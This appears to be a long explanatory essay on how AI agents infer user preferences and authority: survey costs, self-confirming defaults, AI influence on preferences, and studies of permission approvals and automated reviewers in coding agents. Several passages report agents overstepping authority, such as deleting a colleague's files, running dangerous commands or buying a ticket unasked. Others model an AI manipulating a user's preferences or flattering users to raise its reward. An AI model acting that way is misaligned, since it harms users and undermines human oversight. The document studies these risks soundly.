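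The kind of behavior also matters. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to fit their stated values (a rank correlation of 0.30), but what the algorithm promoted from among those posts tended not to (−0.15).

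Likes and reposts fit people's values fairly well. Replies fit them much less well, and among Democrats they went slightly against those values, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. X has reportedly weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues had engagement data for relatively few users and didn't test whether replies cause the mismatch. Still, an agent would do well to give more weight to the accounts someone follows than to the posts they argue with.

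### What goes wrong with asking

Answering takes effort, so platforms that survey their users get few responses to learn from. Milli and colleagues couldn't rule out that their participants got tired after answering questions about 20 tweets.

Answers are also vague or incomplete. In an example from Ellis and Huang, a traveler asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and the agent buys a ticket with an enormous layover. She would have ruled that out if she had thought of it. The agent could have learned this from one flight she had turned down because of its layover.

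People may also give the answer that makes them look good. A shopper, for example, might overstate how healthily they plan to eat. It is hard to know how often users do this with agents. They may be more honest with software than with an interviewer, or less honest if they suspect the company keeps their answers.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. The same woman could say yes to both "Shall I keep buying your usual chips?" and "Would you like me to help you snack less?" within a minute. If a question mentions a price, her answer can shift toward that price, as the students' bids shifted toward their Social Security numbers. An agent can reduce the problem by describing the actual options, such as two small bags or one large one, and by changing their order when it asks again. It should record the question's wording with the answer, for the same reason that it should log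 which brand was ticked.

### Which questions are worth the trouble

An agent should ask only if some possible answer would change what it does. Suppose the pantry is 70% sure that its owner wants large bags, and the wrong size costs her $2 a week in annoyance or overeating. A reliable answer would save her, on average,

*0.3 × $2 = $0.60 a week*

If the interruption is as bad for her as losing $1, the savings from asking make up for it within two weeks. For the milk, the pantry's guess might be 99% likely to be right, with a mistake costing 50 cents. Asking would then save half a cent a week and take nearly four years to make up for the interruption.

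The answer also has to be more reliable than the agent's guess. If the owner's answers were right 90% of the time, asking would still save her 40 cents a week. If they were right only 70% of the time, whichever size she wanted, asking would save her nothing, because the agent could do equally well without it.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, point out that most methods for choosing questions account only for the current task. Suppose having to say which airplane seat she prefers makes a user 0.15 units worse off, and the agent's knowing her answer makes her 0.05 units better off per booking. The question isn't worth asking for one booking, so an agent that evaluates each booking separately will never ask. Over four bookings, however, the answer makes her 0.20 units better off, which is more than the 0.15 she loses by giving it.

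They tested several policies on 180 simulated users with ten tasks each, and subtracted the costs of effort and lost privacy from the benefit.

| When the agent asks | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Never | 6.29 |
| About everything it doesn't know | 4.92 |
| About whatever a small language model ranks as most worth knowing | 5.63 |
| When the answer pays off on the current task | 6.66 |
| When the answer pays off over expected future tasks | 6.76 |

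Asking about everything was worse than never asking, and 73% of those questions were useless. The difference between the last two policies could be due to chance, but it was larger and statistically significant over 20 tasks among users with preferences like airplane seating.

The simulated users either refused to answer or told the exact truth, so the test included the effort of answering but left out vagueness, flattery and the influence of wording. It also treated the burden of being asked as known, though real users differ in how much they mind. Li and colleagues treat a user's willingness to be asked as one more preference to learn. Even when they told agents outright that a user liked to be asked for missing details step by step, the agents often asked too little and filled the gaps with assumptions.

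### Choosing a source for each decision

For frequent, cheap purchases that a user can soon judge, such as milk, the agent can rely on watching her instead of asking. It has a long record of her choices, its mistakes are small, and answering a question would be more trouble for her than it saved.

Trade-offs are different, because people make them more easily than they describe them. A user may not be able to say what an hour of her time is worth, but she can choose between a direct flight and one that costs $80 less and takes three hours longer. The lottery experiment suggests that an agent can learn as much from a few difficult comparisons like this as from a written instruction. The experiment covered only choices under risk, so an agent could need more comparisons for flights or furniture.

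Users can best convey limits, exceptions and reasons by stating them. If a user's son is allergic to nuts, she can say so in one sentence, while an agent might never work it out from a log of groceries without nuts. The same is true if she bought decaffeinated coffee for her father. Agents have done badly at inferring the limits of a habit from the evidence, and a user can often explain those limits in a few seconds.

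When what a user says conflicts with what she does, a record of her habits helps the agent notice the conflict. The record may also show more deliberate behavior, such as buying small bags of chips, that supports one side. The agent can then ask what arrangement she wants, which is a better question than whether she likes chips.

Watching is least useful for rare and expensive decisions such as picking a health plan, where the agent may have a record of only one real choice by the user. The agent could ask about the user's medical needs, show two or three plans with their likely costs in a good year and a bad one, and let the user choose.

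## When the agent shapes the behavior it learns from

An agent that shows a user three health plans out of forty influences which one she picks. If it then records her pick as evidence of what she wants, that evidence partly reflects the agent's own selection.

An agent can affect its own evidence in three ways. It frames the choice when it preselects a plan or lists it first. It controls which options the user sees, so she can't pick any of the 37 plans it left out. It may also change her tastes, as when someone who receives the same coffee every week for a year comes to like it. Only the third contradicts the fifth premise, that the agent's conduct doesn't alter her ranking, but all three can make the record of her choices misleading. For example, once the smart pantry had replaced the small bags of chips with large ones, its owner could no longer show that she preferred small ones.

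### A default that confirms itself

Suppose half of an agent's users prefer coffee A and half prefer coffee B. The agent preselects A. Of its users, 60% accept whatever it preselects, and the other 40% choose for themselves and split evenly. The share who order A is then

*60% + ½ × 40% = 80%*

An agent that treats orders as preferences concludes that 80% of users prefer A, so it keeps A as the default. The next month, 80% order A again, which looks like confirmation. If the agent had started with B as the default, it would have concluded just as confidently that 80% prefer B. So many users accept the default that it would get most orders even if everyone who chose actively wanted the other coffee.

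Randomly varying the default exposes the error. When the agent preselects B, only about 20% of users order A. Even a test with ten users would be informative. If 80% of users would order A regardless of the default, the chance that two or fewer of the ten would order it with B preselected is less than one in 10,000.

As with pension enrollment, the test doesn't show what the passive users want. They might all prefer A or all prefer B. Goldin and Reck suggest learning about such people by varying something, such as time pressure, that changes how easily the default sways them but not what they prefer. An agent could present the choice when users have a free moment and see what some of the usually passive ones pick when they pay attention.

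Logging who proposed each option is easier than experimenting but less informative. The log would show that every user who ordered A had accepted the agent's proposal, so the agent would have reason to distrust the 80%. It still couldn't tell which of those users wanted A. If it discarded every accepted proposal, only the orders for B would remain, and it would conclude that everybody prefers B.

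### What experiments cost

In the example above, varying the default does no harm on average, because 30 passive users in every 100 get the wrong coffee either way. But if 70% of both the active and the passive users preferred A, more passive users would get the wrong coffee whenever the default wasn't A.

| Per 100 orders | A preselected | B preselected |
|---|---|---|
| Passive users who get the wrong coffee | 18 | 42 |
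| Active users who have to change the order | 12 | 28 |

For every 100 orders with B preselected, 24 more people therefore end up with the wrong coffee and 16 more have to correct the order. If the agent tests B on a tenth of its orders, about two more people per 100 orders get the wrong coffee. This may be acceptable for coffee, but a randomly chosen default could leave someone in the wrong health plan for a year. The agent should also get users' consent before it preselects options at random, since some users take a default as advice.

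Large companies can spread the burden of experiments over many people, while an agent that learns from only one user has to run them all on her. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment in which Netflix made certain categories of titles more prominent for five weeks, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The changes were about as large as those in the company's routine tests.

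Response times might reduce the need for experiments. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) rely on evidence that people usually decide faster when they care more about the difference between two options. If two opposite defaults pull an indifferent person equally hard, response times can help reveal how many people prefer each option. The method's prediction was very accurate on data from an earlier experiment, which included a neutral presentation to check it against. However, speed can also depend on whether a decision is instinctive or considered, so a user who taps "reorder" in half a second may strongly prefer that coffee or may just be acting out of habit.

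### Options the user never meets

A system that rarely shows something gets few responses to it, so it has little evidence for showing it more often. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found an example on a large short-video platform. The platform wanted people to sleep more, so it recorded videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. It made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. for randomly selected users.

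These users' late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have watched. The users' responses to the reminders gave the recommendation software new evidence, and it then showed them more celebrity videos.

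On this account, the campaign uncovered an interest that the platform's records had missed. An agent can likewise learn something by occasionally suggesting a food or restaurant outside the user's usual range. But the campaign was meant to protect people's sleep, and what it revealed made the software better able to keep them awake. The platform measured what people watched, not whether they were glad to be watching it at three in the morning.

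### Evidence that AI systems change what people want

The best recent experiments on changing preferences are about conversation rather than shopping. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

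Most of that gap comes from the human group moving away from AI. By the paper's counts, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had wanted an AI to begin with, so the AI group moved only about two points and the human group about 17. The experiment shows that a short experience can change what people choose next, whichever partner they meet.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The researchers randomly assigned conversation topics, and the share choosing AI rose by 11.6 points among people assigned personal topics but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal ones. So the content of the conversations seems to have mattered,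 not just the passage of time.

These are changes in what people said they would choose, and some of the change may come from learning what talking to an AI is like. In the shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. They may have the same tastes as before, like someone who orders a dish again after discovering that it is good.

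Learning explains less when people want something more while liking it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults were assigned to chat with one of five versions of an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and relationship-seeking and others cold and formal.

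In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Yet people who had used the warm versions ended the month wanting future AI companionship more, by about 6 points, and their emotional and social health was no better. Across the trial, 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less. The warm versions caused only some of these cases, about one extra for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

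An agent that learned from first impressions would have picked a warm personality, and growing demand for companionship would have seemed to confirm that choice. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings, which developers typically use to train AI models, overestimate how much people will approve of this behavior in the long run. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that flattering AI can also affect how users experience other people.

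Some of what people want from AI shifts less easily. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread what they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. They may have been inclined to agree with their own words, and a broad description can stay accurate while specific preferences change. None of these experiments tested whether an agent that buys groceries changes what its user likes to eat.

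### Bob and the conspiracy theories

If an agent can change what its user wants, its designers have to decide which version of those wants it should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a person scores the AI's actions with a reward function that depends on her state of mind, which those actions can change.

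In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal when the AI stops. The original Bob never wants to see such material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. The converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to stop being one. If each step is a day, their scores are

| | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
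|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximizes the total of Bob's scores over ten days, with each day scored by whoever Bob is that day. Leaving him alone earns 10 × 10 = 100. Showing him conspiracy theories every day costs 100 on the first day, when the original Bob is still the judge, and then earns 100 a day:

*−100 + 9 × 100 = 800*

So the AI converts him. Over two days it would have left him alone, since converting him would score 0 and leaving him alone would score 20. Over three days or more, converting him scores higher. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible states of mind. If the changed person would give higher average scores than the original person ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always choose to change them.

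They compare eight objectives, and none of them works well everywhere.

| How the AI is judged | What it does to the original Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each day by the Bob of that day | Converts him | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Every day by the Bob at the end | Converts him, even if there is only one day | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Every day by the Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
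| Each day by the Bob there would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve on that path |
| By the Bob of each day, but the AI may not change how he develops | Leaves him alone | Often permits almost nothing |
| By the current Bob, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Misses harm that comes later, as with clickbait |
| Every day by one Bob that the designers pick | Depends on which Bob they pick | Requires the designers to know which Bob is right |
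| By every possible Bob, each of whom must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits almost nothing |

Judging an agent by what the user originally wanted can also harm the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

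Some of these objectives resemble ones already in use. Recommendation software that maximizes total clicks is close to letting each day's user judge that day. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is close to letting the user at the end judge everything that came before, which rewards the chatbot for flattering people into a good rating.

Lowering the original Bob's score for being converted to −10,000, to reflect how bad he considers it, would not resolve the conflict. The converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the model has no rule for choosing between them. Adding up their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both, which is as hard to establish as it was that a dollar meant the same to the pantry owner at noon and in the evening.

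The example becomes harder if the story changes and the numbers stay the same. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want, or leave her alone. If it nudges her, she becomes energetic and is glad it did. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. No formula based only on the scores and how they change can treat the two cases differently, because they are mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI already knows every reward function the person could have, so better inference wouldn't solve the problem.

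### Influence that people want

Human advisers influence people too. A good doctor changes what a patient wants to eat, and a good teacher can make a student like a subject she used to hate. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason to use an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. An agent also can't avoid influence entirely, because when it lists coffees, it has to put one of them first.

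This is a good argument against forbidding agents to influence anyone, but it doesn't make the record more reliable. A waiter who recommends the fish knows that the next order for fish partly reflects his advice, while an agent that logs only the order will conclude that the customer likes fish. An agent judged by the user's later approval also benefits from any change that makes her easier to please, whether or not she wanted to change.

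Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, offer a way to distinguish welcome from unwelcome influence. Besides second-order desires, such as wishing to like vegetables, people have preferences about how their wants change. Someone might be happy to learn to like vegetables by cooking them, but object to an app that got the same result with subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak second-order desire shouldn't automatically override a strong everyday one. For example, a passing wish to like vegetables wouldn't justify an agent changing what someone eats for dinner.

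*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast an AI system may shift a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. A limit could catch gradual changes that nobody asked for. But the system would have to measure the person's preferences, perhaps from a record it had already influenced. The same limit could also block a large change the person had requested.

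### Helping a user eat better

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food.

An assistant trained to maximize a user's eventual satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. She would keep eating badly and be truly satisfied, so we couldn't tell from her satisfaction whether the assistant had helped her or talked her out of her goal.

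Alice asked to be influenced, so an assistant that avoided all influence would fail her. Her request also suggests a better standard than satisfaction, which is a result she and the assistant agree on at the start and that reassurance can't easily change, such as four home-cooked dinners a week or a blood-pressure target from her doctor. They could also agree on methods. She might welcome seeing vegetables at the top of the menu and no burger restaurants in the suggestions, but not alarming messages about heart attacks.

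Suppose after two months she chooses lentil soup on 80% of evenings. This may be because the assistant has been listing soup first and leaving out the burgers, but she may also have come to like soup. With her agreement, the assistant could show her the full menu in random order for a week. If she goes back to burgers, her tastes probably haven't changed much, but she may still want to keep the arrangement because it does what she asked for. If she keeps choosing soup, the menu no longer explains her choice, though habit still might.

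Alice may also change her mind about the goal. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that whether an AI should follow a change in someone's moral preferences depends on what caused the change. If Alice relaxes her diet after her doctor gives her good test results, the assistant should accept her new aim. But her new aim is weak evidence that the old one was wrong if she adopts it after the assistant has spent weeks telling her not to worry.

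If the assistant immediately grants her request for fast food tonight, the arrangement is useless on the evenings she set it up for, but if it refuses forever, she can't end something she started. She could have agreed at the outset that any change takes effect the next day, as new limits did in Allcott and colleagues' screen-time experiment.

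## What approvals show about the authority users want to give

Alice told her assistant explicitly what it could refuse her. Most people never discuss with an agent what it may do. They tap "allow" when it asks to do something, and after a few hundred taps a designer might wonder whether they want it to stop asking. Inferring that they do relies on the sixth premise, that a good record entitles an agent to act more widely.

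The best data come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, for example to install a program or delete a folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running most commands. Its users are largely software developers, so people who use an agent for groceries and email may behave differently.

### Commands and plans

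According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Claude Code can also write a plan before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic thinks many people approve individual requests by reflex, though it concedes most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

This could be a framing effect. A user might approve a deletion when it appears as a line of code in her fortieth request of the day, but object to the same deletion when it appears in a plan written in plain English. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of edited files give users the most information about what they are approving, while requests showing a single command give them the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports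 of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was that the user approved a command but couldn't tell what it would do to the files.

But plans differ from commands in much more than presentation. For one thing, a plan covers many actions. Suppose a user objects to any single step 3% of the time, however the agent presents it, and a plan has 16 steps. If her objections are independent, the chance that she objects to at least one step is

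*1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%*

That would account for the whole gap, even if she read plans no more carefully than commands. The match is this close only if there are 16 steps, but that number is plausible. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each user instruction leads to about ten actions on average.

Users can also reject a plan because they want it revised. In Anthropic's documentation, the option to reject a plan is "No, keep planning", and it lets the user explain what to change. Many of the rejected 39% may be drafts that users sent back for changes.

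People may also care more about plans than about how they are carried out, as a homeowner may care where the sink goes but not which screws the builder uses. In the roughly 400,000 sessions that Anthropic analyzed, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

The 97% and 39% figures don't isolate the effect of framing, because they come from different requests. To isolate it, researchers could take one action and randomly show users either the raw command or a description of what it would change.

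### One dangerous command

If nearly every request deserves approval, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore tested how people respond to a request that doesn't deserve approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

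Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode did equally well throughout.

The testers also refused only six commands that auto mode did not block, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

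The testers weren't working on their own projects, however, so they had no files of their own to lose and couldn't know which folder held a colleague's only copy of something. Each tester saw one dangerous command, and Anthropic was testing its own product. People who click quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth request, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop from 17% to 5%.

People did much better in a study with fewer requests and plainer wording. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and banking. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven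 59.6% of the time.

A lounge pass is less risky than a destructive command. Some of the seven actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which most people allowed. Still, the 13.6% figure probably depends a lot on how many requests people face and how easy those requests are to understand.

### How much an approval is worth

Suppose that 1% of commands are dangerous, so that 10,000 commands include 100 dangerous ones and 9,900 safe ones. If reviewers approve 86.4% of the dangerous commands, as the testers did, and 97% of the safe ones, the share of approved commands that are dangerous is

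*86.4 / (86.4 + 9,603) ≈ 0.9%*

It was 1% before anyone reviewed them.

| Who reviews the 10,000 commands | Dangerous commands approved | Safe commands approved | Danger among approved commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% |
| People, on average | 86 | 9,603 | 0.9% |
| People after 50 or more requests | 95 | 9,603 | 1.0% |
| Auto mode | 11 | 9,860 | 0.1% |

These figures combine results from different groups. The 86.4% comes from paid testers and the 97% from ordinary users, whose requests included some dangerous ones. The last row assumes that auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that rate for 10,000 actions from employees' sessions with an earlier version. The 1% is invented, but for any small share of dangerous commands, requiring a person's approval removes only about a tenth of the danger.

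An agent can learn more from one refusal than from one approval. People would refuse about 311 of the 10,000 commands, and 14 of those would be dangerous. That is 4.4%, more than four times the original rate.

A user who would be glad never to see another request will approve a safe command, and so will a user who wants to check every command herself. An agent can't tell these two users apart even after a thousand approvals of safe commands, much as it couldn't tell which coffee a shopper liked better from 40 taps on "reorder".

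### Saying yes and still wanting to be asked

Another group in Yan's study set rules before the simulated day began. They told the agent to go ahead, ask first or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The 35 people in this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10.

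Nearly all of these people had declined to give the agent permission to spend their money and read their messages. When it asked them a few minutes later about actions that went beyond their instructions, they approved 133 out of 199. An agent that learned from the approvals would conclude that they were mostly happy to give it that permission.

The rules were broad, which may be why so many people chose "ask". Someone who would pay for a taxi but not a lounge pass can't say so with a single rule about spending. But in that case her approval of the taxi covered only the taxi, and an agent would be wrong to extend it to purchases in general. The study was also short and involved no real money or messages.

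Developers give other reasons for saying yes. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. Interviewees mentioned deadlines and the large number of requests. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". For people like this, approving may have become a habit triggered by the request. Salerno and colleagues conclude that an agent shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "allow" as enough evidence that the user wants it to make the same decision for her in future.

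Even people who check an agent's work carefully may not check its requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among other developers, the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who hadn't. This may be because heavier users hear about more problems, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

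Some of these developers may approve quickly because they plan to check the result. That can be sensible for code, which they can test and often restore, but their quick approvals are weak evidence that they would let an agent send an email or make a payment unsupervised. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant more autonomy, 59% of the 175 usable answers mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of what it was doing or a way to undo it.

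### Experienced users

Some users turn off approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

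That is plausible, but interruptions could rise without anyone becoming more watchful. A user who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing one, whereas a user who approves everything automatically has to interrupt it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic notes. And people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

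Users most often interrupted the agent to correct it or supply technical details it lacked, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Similarly, about 65% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who did so because it was about to run a risky command. Many experienced users seem to stop checking individual commands but keep control over the goal.

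Turning on automatic approval is better evidence that a user wants to delegate than tapping "allow" is, because it takes a deliberate step away from the default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting at least some commands run without a request for approval. But what people choose depends on what else is available. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had to choose until April 2026 between approving actions frequently and giving the agent full access with less oversight. A developer who chose full access may have wanted fewer interruptions but still wanted someone or something to check the agent's actions.

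### Fewer interruptions or wider authority

Codex now has an automated reviewer too, and there is a good case for such systems, because users dislike constant approval requests and auto mode caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the flagged sessions may not be typical of either mode.

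Automated review does less well when an action's danger depends on something the user hasn't said. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated reviewers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from certain experiments without saying whose, and the agent proposes deleting a colleague's. The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was assumed to have authorized.

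Of those 143 actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a statement of the missing rules, the reviewers' error rates on the recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The reviewers also blocked fewer of the actions that the user had authorized.

This makes the main limit of Anthropic's experiment more important. Its paid testers lacked the knowledge that users have of their own projects, such as which files belong to a colleague. The comparison of 89% with 13.6% therefore leaves out the cases in which users who read the request have the greatest advantage over an automated reviewer.

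Automated reviewers can also read too much into an approval. Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted, and the reviewer let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. Anthropic writes that "one approval isn't a pattern", and it advises keeping careful human review for systems where a mistake would have very serious consequences.

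The less favorable reading of the 97% is that people approve with too little attention for their approvals to count as consent to wider authority. The evidence supports this reading. If people miss most dangerous commands, that is a reason both to use more reliable automated review and not to treat their approvals as a considered grant of authority.

Auto mode does extend the agent's delegated authority, though, since whatever the reviewer passes runs without asking the user. The extension may well be justified by the harm it prevents or by a user's informed decision to accept it, but not by the 97%.

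It also matters what happens after an automated reviewer flags an action. For a third group in Yan's study, the reviewer flagged all seven actions that went beyond the user's instructions and asked the user about them, and users approved 46% of them. Auto mode blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, and the agent then usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If it asks, the user could be as inattentive as before.

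### Automatic review as the default

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans, and later for interactive sessions on every plan. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some were asked whether they wanted to switch.

Making auto mode the default changes what Anthropic can learn from its users. When manual approval was the default, users had to turn on automatic approval themselves. Now a session in auto mode may belong to someone who prefers it or to someone who never noticed the change. Automatic enrollment in retirement plans raised the same problem, and as with those plans, some users may take the default as advice.

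Claude Code's prompt for approving plans makes it harder to tell how much authority a user wants to give. According to Anthropic's documentation, the first option for approving a plan is usually "Yes, and use auto mode". A user who picks it may want auto mode, or may just like the plan and take the first "yes" on the list.

Claude Code has to start in some mode, and the old default of manual approval also influenced what users chose, so none of this makes the new default wrong. But a rise in the use of auto mode since August is poor evidence that users want to delegate more. Anthropic could get better evidence by asking users between tasks which mode they want, showing the modes side by side with none preselected and a plain description of what each lets the agent do. Switching back to manual approval is also good evidence of what a user wants, though few users may do it.

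## When a learned preference justifies wider authority

A user who compares an agent's modes and picks one has decided how much the agent may do. An agent that has only a record of her behavior must infer how much she would allow, and it can get this wrong even if it is right about everything else she wants.

Suppose a user flies to see her mother every December, always on the same morning flight, and has asked her agent to watch the fares. The price of a nonrefundable ticket drops to $500, the lowest of the year, and the agent buys it. That evening, she goes to buy the same ticket and finds that the agent has already bought it.

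The agent correctly predicted her choice, and it knew she wanted this flight at this price. But she had asked it only to watch the fares, so it spent $500 of her money without permission. She may be pleased with the ticket and still object. If her mother had called that afternoon with a change of plan, she would have lost the money. She also now has to wonder what else the agent might buy.

Permission can also exist without a matching preference. A user who lets her agent buy whatever her roommate adds to the shopping list has permitted it to buy anchovies if the roommate lists them, even if she can't stand them.

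The agent bought the ticket the traveler would have bought anyway, but she still lost something if she valued making the decision herself.

### The value of deciding for oneself

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured in a laboratory how much people value making a decision for its own sake. A participant could choose a project herself or let a partner choose it, and the project's chance of success depended on the effort of whoever chose. She named the lowest effort from her partner at which she would hand over the decision. At that level, keeping the decision and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her. Later she put a cash value on two lotteries that had the same chances and prizes as those two options but involved no decision.

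Suppose a participant considered keeping a decision and handing it over equally good. If she cared only about the prizes, she would value the two resulting lotteries equally. If she instead valued the lottery from handing over the decision at $12 and the one from keeping it at $10, deciding for herself was worth about $2 to her. A large majority of the participants valued the decision for its own sake in this way.

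They were dealing with another person whose interests partly differed from their own, and people may feel differently about software. Many users get an agent because they don't want to think about buying milk. The traveler may be happy never to choose milk again but want to book the visit to her mother herself. The agent can't learn this from which flights she takes, because she takes the same flight whoever books it.

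### When to act and when to ask

The calculation of whether the pantry should ask about bag sizes leads to a rule for any single decision. Suppose for now that the user doesn't mind who decides and always answers correctly. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's intended action is right, *L* what she loses if it is wrong, and *c* what it costs her to answer a question. The agent should act without asking only when

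*(1 − p) × L < c*, or *p > 1 − c/L*

When *c* is 20 cents, the required confidence rises quickly with the stakes. The last column shows how many consecutive decisions the agent would have to get right to support that confidence. If its true error rate were higher than the rule allows, a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Decision | Loss if wrong | Confidence needed | Decisions without a mistake |
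|---|---|---|---|
| A grocery item | $2 | 90% | 29 |
| A subscription she can cancel at any time | $5 | 96% | 74 |
| A nonrefundable fare | $500 | 99.96% | about 7,500 |

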